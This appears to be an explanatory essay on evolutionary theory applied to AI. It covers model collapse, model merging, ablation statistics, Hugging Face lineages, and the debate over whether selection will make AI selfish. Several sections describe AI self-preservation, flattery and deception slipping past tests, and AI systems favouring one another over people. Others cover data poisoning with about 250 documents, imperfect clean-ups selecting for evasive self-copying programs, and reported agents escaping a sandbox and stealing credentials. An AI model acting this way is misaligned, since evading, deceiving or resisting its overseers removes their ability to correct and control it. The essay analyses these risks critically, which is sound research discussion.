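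Other researchers express the requirement as a proportion. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, stayed stable on simple artificial data when 90% of each training set was fresh. Some of this disagreement is only a difference in reporting, since a count and a proportion are equivalent when the training set has a fixed size.

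But the two rules give different results if training adds a consistent error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in diffusion models and shows that one of them, truncation (cutting the model's noise process short), is enough to push a line of models steadily away from the real data. Suppose every round of training shifts a model by the same amount $b$, and real data make up a share $g$ of the training set. If the parent is off by $d$, its child is off by $(1-g)d + b$, so the error settles at $b/g$, which is larger when the share of real data is smaller. The table shows what happens when each generation gets ten real samples.

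| Inherited samples | Share of real data | Diversity kept under drift | Generations for drift to halve diversity without real data | Final error from a steady bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8% | 95% | 138 | $21b$ |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 95% | 1,386 | $201b$ |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0005% | 95% | 1.4 million | $200{,}001b$ |

With two million samples, drift would take over a million generations to halve the overall diversity, so ten real samples would be protecting the line against a very small threat. They would do almost nothing to counter a steady bias. Even with this many samples, chance can remove rare items in a single generation.

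Keeping old data helps with both problems. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that a line of models inevitably loses its variance if all its data are replaced with synthetic samples every generation, while keeping the original data limits this loss. Languages with little text online may be affected first, since the data often cover them thinly.

### How trained networks departed from the equation

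Gilestro ran the same loop with real neural networks. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data and collapsed more slowly than the drift equation predicts, though some of the variety they preserved was spurious. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than predicted. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations without real data it produced only a single blurred shape. Adding about 10% real digits preserved all thirty kinds.

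He could reproduce both departures by adding one adjustable term to the copying step. The correction is useful, but he had to measure the direction of the bias for each kind of network. A developer could not have used the drift equation alone to predict whether a new design would collapse faster or slower than expected.

Gilestro also applies the count rule to data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest saw twenty times more data than the smallest. The drift equation can't explain this result, because a poisoned model doesn't resample a parent model's output. The two cases may have nothing in common except that a small number was enough.

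### Merging as recombination

A line of models is asexual if each model learns from one parent. Developers can also *merge* models, usually by averaging their weights, and thousands of merged models are available online. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes this work as evolution. The company wants a diverse ecosystem of specialised models that compete and combine their skills.

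Biology gives one reason to expect that merging models will weaken useful traits and another to expect that it will combine them. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare favourable variant until it disappeared. Genes avoid this because organisms inherit them whole or not at all. But when the weights of three models are averaged, a change that only one of them carries keeps a third of its strength. On the other hand, sex can bring together useful variants that arose in different individuals, which biologists call the Fisher-Muller effect.

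Gilestro found that merging specialist models helped on easy tasks but not on hard ones. He trained specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic from one shared base model, then merged them by averaging. On easy tasks, the merged models scored 65% overall and the best specialist scored 59%. With a larger base model, the scores were 87% and 81%. On hard tasks, the merged model only tied with the best specialist, at 41%, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%. He attributes the difference to how much skill there is for averaging to dilute, but hasn't tested whether the gap grows in proportion to that skill.

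He then followed three lineages of small language models for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset. Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every generation kept up for three generations, then fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Those that never merged finished at about 80%, the same as a single model that learned all six skills. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back gave 66%.

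Several predictions from population genetics failed in this experiment, although Gilestro writes that the field "transfers almost wholesale". In theory, lineages with a choice would refuse partners that had little new to offer. They refused more often over time, but the refusals followed the generation number rather than the partner's knowledge. A fixed rule of merging early and then stopping worked equally well. Gilestro also expected selection to make the early lead from merging permanent, but when he replaced the worst lineage each generation with a copy of the best, the lead still vanished by the fifth generation.

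Animal lineages that stay apart long enough can become unable to interbreed, because changes that are harmless in each lineage clash when combined. Gilestro trained pairs of networks separately for up to 6.4 times the length of their original training and found no such incompatibility. Each network had forgotten the categories the other could recognize and scored about 50% alone, but the model made by averaging the two networks scored 95.5%. Merging failed when the two networks had learned contradictory conventions, such as answering the same sort of question with "yes/no" or with "1/2". As he gave pairs of image classifiers conflicting labels for more categories, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

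This suggests that asking both parent models the same questions before merging and counting their disagreements could help predict the damage from merging, using little compute. Across 39 pairs of language models, the number of disagreements correlated moderately with that damage (0.45), while the distance between the parents' weights showed no detectable association with it.

Other expectations from biology have not been tested in language models. Gilestro hypothesizes that merging will do harm when skills depend on one another, and that how widely a population mixes will matter, but he has tested these ideas only in simulations. Most of his language-model comparisons rest on three training runs, or five at most. By his account, two of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. He has published the code, so other researchers can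 repeat the work.

### Removing parts from AI models

Gilestro worked out a pattern from stated conditions and then looked for it. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026), an independent researcher, first measured a pattern in AI, then found a similar one in organisms and inferred a common cause.

Spiro compares AI models with organisms by their *distribution of fitness effects*. In biology, this is the shares of mutations that help an organism, harm it or make no difference, and the sizes of those effects. In place of mutations, Spiro uses *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove or change one component of a model and measure its performance again. He collected 935 ablations from 161 publications. In the 568 that removed a component completely, 68% of removals made the model worse, 19% made no real difference and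 13% improved it. Among the eight organisms in his comparison, 45% to 72% of mutations are harmful and 3% to 5% are beneficial.

Spiro concludes that the statistical structure of evolution is "substrate-independent". He thinks the shape of the fitness landscape determines that structure, whether the search is blind or directed by engineers. If he were right, his finding would be direct evidence for projecting evolutionary patterns onto AI.

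The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms, so he generated artificial samples from published summary statistics. For harmful mutations, he drew many of these samples from a gamma distribution, a standard curve. A close match between such a sample and the AI data therefore partly shows that the AI data resemble the curve. He acknowledges the problem and prefers to rely on the percentages and fitted values.

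Which organism best matches AI also depends on the measure. After Spiro rescaled every distribution to the same average and spread, the fruit fly came closest. Two viruses come closest when the measure is the proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes. The fruit fly is among the more distant organisms by that measure, with only 52% of its mutations harmful.

The fitted value does not support Spiro either. The shape value of a gamma distribution is low when most effects are tiny and a few are very large. Spiro's value for AI, 0.65, is above the biological range he gives, 0.2 to 0.6, although he describes it as within that range. The uncertainty around his estimate, 0.59 to 0.72, only just overlaps the range. He cites a value of about 0.2 for humans, at which the standard deviation of the harmful effects is 2.2 times their average, compared with 1.2 times at 0.65.

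### Where the beneficial removals came from

Spiro attributes the high share of beneficial changes to engineers looking for improvements instead of waiting for accidents. But people usually run an ablation to show that a component of a finished model is worth having, not to improve the model by removing it.

The way the data were collected is another reason for doubt. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand, and a language model extracted the other 795 from papers. None of the hand-collected changes was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ones. He explains that he had collected only complete removals by hand, while the language model also found substitutions that improved performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 13% comes from complete removals. If his 140 cases are among those 568, about 17% of the removals that the language model extracted were beneficial,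 compared with none of his.

Some of the extra cases may be real, since Spiro took his own sample from landmark papers, which may report few failures. Others could be sign errors. Spiro counts a removal as beneficial if the reported number rises, but for some measures, such as error rate, lower is better. Unless someone reverses the sign for those measures, a harmful removal looks like an improvement. Checking a random sample of the extracted cases against the original papers would show how common this is.

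### Would any complicated machine do the same?

Most random changes to a working machine make it worse, and a few make it much worse. Spiro asks whether removing parts from a Boeing 737 would give the same kind of distribution, and accepts that the effects of changes to ordinary software are also skewed, with heavy tails. He cites *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) for this, but that paper addresses a different question, whether artificial faults resemble real ones.

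There is better evidence on how often changes to software do nothing. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the changes left a program still passing all its tests, and the share was at least 21.2% in every program. Spiro's figure of 32% for minor changes to AI models is well within what one would expect from ordinary software.

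Software isn't a perfect control, because people also copy, modify and discard programs. Schulte and colleagues suggest that this history made programs robust. They also found that harmless changes could be useful, as biologists believe they are in organisms. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each without testing for the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. Machines that nobody had copied and improved over generations would make a better control.

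The drift formula follows from stated conditions, so anyone can work out what should happen when a condition changes. More real data should raise diversity by a known amount, and the formula should fail for a biased learner. By contrast, Spiro infers his proposed cause, the shape of the fitness landscape, from the same effects it is supposed to explain. He does predict that the shape value for AI will stay between 0.4 and 0.7 in future data. If it does, he will have found a regularity in AI research, but it could be unrelated to evolution in fruit flies.

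His theory is loose enough that he counted a mixed result as partly confirming one of its predictions. He expected young families of architectures to tolerate more changes, and tested this on a recent family called Mamba. Overall, 16% of the changes made no difference, fewer than the 19% he used as a benchmark. All 23 complete removals did harm, while six of ten minor changes were neutral.

### Bursts of invention and repeated inventions

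Spiro's main reply to the software objection is that modular machines in general wouldn't also show evolutionary bursts and convergence. He listed 125 named AI architectures from 2012 to 2024. The largest numbers appeared in 2017, after the invention of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and in 2021, when new image models spread. He compares these bursts with the spread of trilobites in the Cambrian and of mammals after the dinosaurs.

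He measures burstiness by dividing the standard deviation of the yearly number of new architectures by its average. The result for AI is 0.53, which is lower than the values for trilobites (0.79) and mammals (2.19), although he places it between them. By this measure, AI architectures appeared more steadily than either group.

The running total of architectures follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142 and accounts for 99.4% of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a running total can only rise and many smooth curves will fit it well. The forecast is easy to check because it leaves room for only about 17 more architectures, though the answer will depend on which ones people count.

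As evidence of convergence, Spiro lists 14 features that different research groups invented three to five times each. They include attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more than others, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, attention and gating each still had four origins.

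AI researchers read one another's papers, however, so their repeated inventions are less independent than traits that evolve separately in different species. Spiro therefore calls his counts upper bounds. If five inventions were correlated at 0.5, the formula for effective sample size would count them as only 1.7 independent ones. The repeated inventions may still show that certain engineering problems have few good solutions, as vision does for animals, which would help forecast the components of future designs. They wouldn't support Spiro's more ambitious pairings, such as attention with camera eyes and gating with the ion channels of cells, which are alike only when described in very general terms.

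### Family trees on Hugging Face

Architectures are general designs, but developers also modify particular models and publish the results on websites such as Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the 1.86 million models on that site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. When someone *fine-tunes* a model by training it further, they can record which model they started from. These records link parent models to their children, and some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

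Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short labels for things like licence, language and task. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent. If mutations were random, a model should resemble its parent more than its siblings, because a child differs from its parent by one set of changes while two siblings differ by two. The researchers concluded that changes are frequent and that a model's children tend to change in the same direction.

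Suppose each child independently changes a label with probability $u$, always to the same new value. It matches its parent with probability $1-u$, and two siblings match each other with probability $(1-u)^2+u^2$, so siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if $u$ is greater than a half. But licences changed in only 15% of cases and tasks in 23%. At 23%, children would match their parent 77% of the time and each other 65% of the time. These changes can't explain the result unless they are concentrated in certain families.

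Labels that the website or its software creates may explain more of the similarity between sibling models. Hugging Face gives a fine-tuned model a tag that names its parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so if the comparison included it, siblings would look alike whatever their abilities. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in model cards, the pages that describe each model, but software writes some of those too. About 30% of the cards for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

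Large families also dominate the average, because a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, while a model with two children has one. Based on Laufer and colleagues' totals, the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. Their result may therefore describe the families of a few very popular models better than a typical family.

Individual labels change in a clearer direction. For licences, the researchers searched for the order of the 20 most common types that best fitted the changes from parent to child models. Models changed between 140 pairs of licences, and in 94% of those pairs the changes mostly followed that order. Random changes would also fit their best order somewhat more than half the time, but not nearly this well. Models tended to move from restrictive commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to more permissive ones,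 sometimes even though the original licence required derived models to keep its terms.

The tasks also changed in a consistent order. They moved from general ones, such as filling in missing words, towards translation and text generation, and then towards classification and reinforcement learning. Derived models listed fewer languages than their parents and increasingly listed only English. Their model cards were about half as long.

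Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. Habits alone could produce the trends, even if the models themselves did not change. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model for English customers may list only English, although the model can still answer in French. Licences can change because an uploader picks a familiar one without reading the original terms.

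The family trees are also incomplete, because they include only relationships that people recorded and leave out merged models and companies' closed models. *PhyloLM*, an online tool, instead draws trees from the measured similarity of language models. It might reveal relatives that nobody recorded, but it could also group models that merely resemble each other, as the tree of football codes did with Canadian and American football.

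The Hugging Face data mostly show directed variation, which can shift a population's average without selection. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, which they compare to the spread of innovations. Spiro's curve for architectures may also reflect the spread of innovations and need no further evolutionary explanation. To detect selection, researchers would have to count descendants, for example by checking whether openly licensed models have more descendants than equally capable models with restrictive licences.

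## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Counting descendants could show which AI models multiply fastest, but not whether those models are dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they probably will be. His paper gives reasons for the prediction that Sutskever had made in a sentence.

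### Two premises and a broad definition

The argument that selection will make AI systems selfish has two main premises. The first is that competition between companies and between armed forces may make natural selection a dominant influence on AI. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, careful developers can't solve the problem by building safe systems, because less careful developers will build selfish systems that spread faster.

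Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, such as its genes or its code, often at the expense of others. The individual need not intend this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and soon disappear.

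By this definition, an AI system that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes systems that help people build more intelligent AI if the result is harder to understand. Spreadsheet programs that replaced bookkeepers would be selfish by the same standard. A proof that AI will be selfish in this sense would therefore not show that it will lie to people or resist being switched off.

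Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will inherit traits because developers copy earlier systems or reuse their designs and data. Some systems will also spread more than others. This is the strongest part of the argument, and the family trees on Hugging Face support at least the claims about variation and inheritance.

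Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime, because programs could change their own code thousands of times an hour. But a change to the code only produces a new variant. Selection also requires some variants to be copied more than others, and a trait such as loyalty to users might take months to affect which ones are.

### Traits that might spread

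For the second premise, Hendrycks suggests several traits that could help an AI system spread, including being useful and merely appearing useful. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true, so when people are wrong, they reward the model for agreeing with them. Self-preservation could also spread, even if no system wishes to survive, because a company is more likely to keep a system so involved in its daily work that stopping it would be costly than one that is easy to switch off.

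He adds a general argument about rules. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, so it should do at least as well. This is correct if nobody reacts to the extra options. But customers may prefer an agent that can't commit fraud in their name, just as employers prefer honest accountants, and then having fewer options is an advantage.

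Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have picked up abilities nobody planned. At each step the systems performed better, but their developers understood them less. That is a real drawback, but it is evidence that competition favours opaque systems rather than selfish ones.

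### Kinship, favours and morality

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising their mother's offspring. Hendrycks concludes that most of the causes of such behaviour would not make AI systems kind to people.

Animals often help their relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours an act of help if

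$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper and $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of a half, so helping one is worthwhile if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states this condition the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems have a relatedness of about zero, so no benefit to people would justify a cost to the AI. Two copies of the same model would have a relatedness of 1, like identical twins, so kin selection could make AI systems favour one another.

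Unrelated animals can also exchange favours. If $w$ is the chance that the recipient returns the favour and $b$ is now the value of the returned favour, the helper gains on average when $wb > c$. With $c = 1$, helping is worthwhile if there is an 80% chance of getting 5 back, but not if the return is worth only 0.5, even when it is certain. Hendrycks expects people to have less and less to offer as AI improves, so AI systems would exchange favours with each other and leave people out. He compares our position to that of ravens, which people rarely cooperate with.

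Groups whose members cooperate may also outcompete groups whose members don't. This would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AI systems outperformed groups of AI systems alone. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees.

The remaining hope is that more intelligent systems will work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks replies that this will happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems will act on them. A machine that tried to maximise total pleasure, for example, might decide that humans took up too much space and energy and replace them with AI.

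These arguments are good if AI systems are independent and can choose whom to help, but they don't apply while people decide which systems to copy. A sheepdog that herds well makes no sacrifice in the sense of Hamilton's rule, because farmers breed from the best herders. Its cost $c$ is negative, so selection favours helping even when relatedness is zero. The same would apply to an AI system that spread because it served its users. Whether altruism between AI and people needs a special explanation therefore depends on who controls reproduction.

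### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was surprised that Hendrycks had argued for such an alarming conclusion without a formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked Hendrycks to produce one.

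Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions. The first is that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use what economists call *principal-agent* contracts, which tie a worker's reward to results when the worker can't be watched all the time. If AI systems don't mind risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, but people will stop investing in systems that do no work.

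Hendrycks's paper contains part of a reply. Selection for systems that please people could favour flattery, and rewards linked to results don't help if the AI can fake the results. But the paper offers no formal model of this, and neither does Boudry and Friederich's long response to Hendrycks. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model includes an outside evaluator, and a bad evaluator can lead a population astray, but the model has no contracts and no users choosing between rival systems.

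Even a very simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that assistants which mislead their users seem better than honest ones, and so gain a fraction $a$ more copies in each generation. Users see through a fraction $d$ of the misleading assistants each generation and delete them. The ratio of misleading to honest assistants then changes each generation by a factor of

$$(1+a)(1-d)$$

If misleading assistants have a 10% advantage, they spread only when users catch fewer than about 9% of them per generation. If users catch 5%, they take about 209 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, compared with 96 if users catch none. If users catch 20%, misleading assistants die out. Hendrycks has reason to expect users to catch a smaller share as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them, while Cowen's contracts would work by reducing the advantage. Lewontin's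 three conditions hold in all these cases, so nobody can tell from them which effect will be larger.

### From minimal selection to blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses one meaning of natural selection to show that it will happen and a narrower meaning to predict its results. Lewontin's definition is minimal enough to include the deliberate breeding of dogs, but the selection that regularly produces selfish animals is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent picks the winners.

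Hendrycks sets the distinction aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether evolution takes place. It still has a large effect on which traits evolve. For example, many breeders kill aggressive dogs or don't allow them to reproduce, so the aggressive dogs they keep have fewer offspring.

The critics define a population as *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and as *feral* if it has escaped that control. Many cases fall in between, such as house cats, which mostly choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other language models in the wild.

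Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill. They argue only that the result depends on what the breeders want. Their argument also leaves out *instrumental convergence*, the theory that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. That theory predicts behaviour that resembles selfishness, even without natural selection.

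The broad definition of selfishness is again a problem here, because it allows one to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into copying them by making spaniels look cute. Boudry and Friederich call this description misleading rather than false. The breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears, so describing the genes as scheming adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a popular chatbot may have many copies, but that doesn't show that its interests are opposed to those of its users.

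### Airlines and nuclear power

Market competition could still produce dangerous AI that no company wanted, because even companies that would prefer to be careful may have to cut corners to keep up with their rivals.

Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can be ruined. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is their other example. Some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents.

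These cases show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, but its effect on AI could be different. Boudry and Friederich add the condition that consumers, regulators and liability laws must reward safety, and this may be harder to meet for AI. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, but when someone uses a chatbot to run a fraud, the victims are usually other people, and the chatbot's company may lose no customers.

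The critics accept that general AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because a reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while AI could cause harm in many ways that regulators haven't thought of. But they see no reason in this to expect selfishness in particular. They also compare AI models, which are opaque even to the people who build them, to the plants and animals that farmers bred for most of history without knowing about DNA. Those breeders still produced useful crops, though potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

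### What the critics concede

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish and to resist being switched off. They quote an extreme version imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

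Escaping human control would not by itself make selection blind, because a self-improving system could plan its own successors. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why a superintelligent machine would leave its future to trial and error. This offers little reassurance, though, because a machine that deliberately made its successors selfish would be no safer than one whose successors had evolved to be selfish.

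### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 with the paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. They use the term *evolvable AI* for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

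Müller and colleagues distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. For the ecosystem scenario, they draw on decades of experiments with digital organisms, including Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody had designed them.

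Most evolutionary methods in today's AI research belong to the breeder scenario. Developers generate many versions of a prompt or model, test them and keep the best. But Müller and colleagues believe that newer methods, such as the self-editing Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disagrees because people chose the machine's tests and none of its agents reproduced in the wild.

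By this stage both sides agreed that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to make AI selfish, and that AI evolving without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about whether people can keep control of AI's reproduction while breeding it for intelligence. Müller and colleagues doubt it, while Boudry thinks nothing in current practice comes close to a loss of control. Hendrycks goes further than either, arguing that competition between companies is already the kind of selection to worry about.

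### How imperfect control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues draw their most distinctive argument from medicine and farming. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides do the same to insects. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will likewise select most strongly for traits that allow escape, unless the control is perfect.

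Suppose a million copies of a feral program are running on the internet, and ten have an inherited difference that helps them hide. Both kinds triple in number between clean-ups. Each clean-up deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, so each round the ordinary copies fall to 30% of their previous number while the evasive copies grow by half.

| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies |
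|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 51 |
| 8 | 66 | 256 |
| 12 | fewer than 1 | 1,297 |
| 16 | 0 | 6,568 |

The clean-up seems to work for eight rounds, as the number of copies falls from a million to about 320. The program then spreads again, and nearly all the copies are now hard to find.

The claim that only perfect control works is too strong. In the example, if no copy has or acquires the evasive trait, the whole population is gone after about a dozen rounds, even though the clean-up is never perfect. People eradicated smallpox in this way, without vaccinating everyone. Imperfect control fails when escape variants exist or can arise before the population dies out.

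AI systems might not have to rely on chance to gain useful abilities. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares them with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages. A language model could perhaps predict which abilities it needed to survive, then find and add the code for them. The more easily feral programs could do this, the less the smallpox example would apply.

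Boudry accepts the resistance argument for feral AI and thinks such systems would probably be very hard to eliminate. But he doesn't think AI is anywhere near being feral.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think that breeding could itself lead to a loss of control. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control the reproduction of animals and plants. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, and the ability to plan or to understand people could also help a system deceive them and escape. Because the selected trait could itself weaken control, the argument doesn't depend on whether selection for one trait brings others with it.

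Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the machines now easily beat every human player, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example supports his claim that skill doesn't automatically produce a desire for power. It is less helpful on the question of control, because learning chess doesn't help a program leave the computer it runs on. By contrast, an AI agent that writes software and finds security flaws is getting better at the skills it would need to escape. It might have no motive of its own to escape, but someone could instruct it to, or it might do so in pursuit of some other task.

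### How many breeders?

Müller and colleagues, in passages Boudry quotes from the PNAS paper, object that the comparison with domestication assumes a single authority in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and different people want different things. A company may select for obedience, while platforms that use its model may select for attention-grabbing answers or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack.

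Boudry answers that no single authority has ever directed domestication. Countless farmers produced medieval crop varieties, often without a conscious plan. When many breeders want different things, he argues, the population as a whole is less likely to evolve in one direction. A model that criminals have bred for attacks may do harm, but that harm comes from the criminals' intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from the tobacco industry's pursuit of profit.

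He is right that this isn't blind selection in the strict sense, but the distinction matters more for the theory than for the people harmed. It is also harder to draw than he suggests. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention Darwin's category of *unconscious selection*, in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like. Suppose a website automatically gives more traffic to whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest. The owners chose that measure, but they may never have wanted or even noticed the manipulative habits that scored best on it. Here people control reproduction without choosing the trait, so the case has features of both scenarios.

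### Deception and the limits of testing

Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning testers judge a system by its behaviour because they can't fully understand its inner workings. Testers can then easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If ten million people then each give it one task a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

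Testing can also leave behind the faults it can't detect. Imagine 100 of 1,000 candidate models behave badly, and a test catches 90 of them. Of the 910 that pass, 10 are bad, so the test has cut the share of bad models from 10% to about 1%. But if the next models inherit their behaviour from the 910, running the same test again will remove none of the bad ones, because their behaviour is the kind the test misses. A few could later become common if they have some other advantage.

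This helps answer an older objection from Boudry and Friederich, who say it is circular to explain selfishness by supposing that AI systems hide selfish motives during selection, because the systems would already have to be selfish. That is a fair criticism of deliberate scheming as an explanation. But a model can pass a test that misses its faults without having any motive, just as a moth with misleading wing patterns has no plan to fool birds. Boudry and Friederich also want a reason to think that such traits would build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against them, and this is harder to provide.

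In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders selected by appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but dog breeders could recover from their mistakes. A dog that bit someone harmed one household, and the breeder could choose a different parent for the next litter. Müller and colleagues worry about a failure too large to allow a second attempt.

The two sides also disagree about whether current models deceive people. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive abilities and hidden triggers have survived ordinary safety training. Boudry says that language models appear deceptive because they continue stories, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. He adds that developers train against such behaviour when they notice it, so selection works against it.

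In his second essay he goes further and argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deception, because deceiving people doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. This may be true of a single running copy, but not of a line of models. If developers use people's ratings to train the next version, wrong answers that people believe are correct can influence that version. This feedback is weaker than natural selection on moths, but it could still favour misleading answers.

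### Self-copying without evolution

Researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, and also copying themselves by exploiting security flaws. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Müller and colleagues say that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

Readers of Boudry's second essay raised a 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. One reader wrote that the agents had escaped from an isolated environment, stolen credentials and moved their control system between public services over a weekend. The reader called this a form of self-preservation and replication.

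Even if that description is accurate, it doesn't establish natural selection. Showing selection among the agents would require evidence that some made altered copies of themselves and that the more successful alterations became more common. Ideas could also have evolved if the agents shared them, as techniques do in human culture, but showing that would require evidence that the agents kept and passed on the better ones. None of the 2026 incidents discussed in this exchange is a documented case of copying with both inherited variation and selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to define measurable signs that a system has reached that point.

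### Does precaution settle it?

Müller and colleagues don't think governments should wait for such evidence. In their reply, they appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration sets out for environmental damage. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

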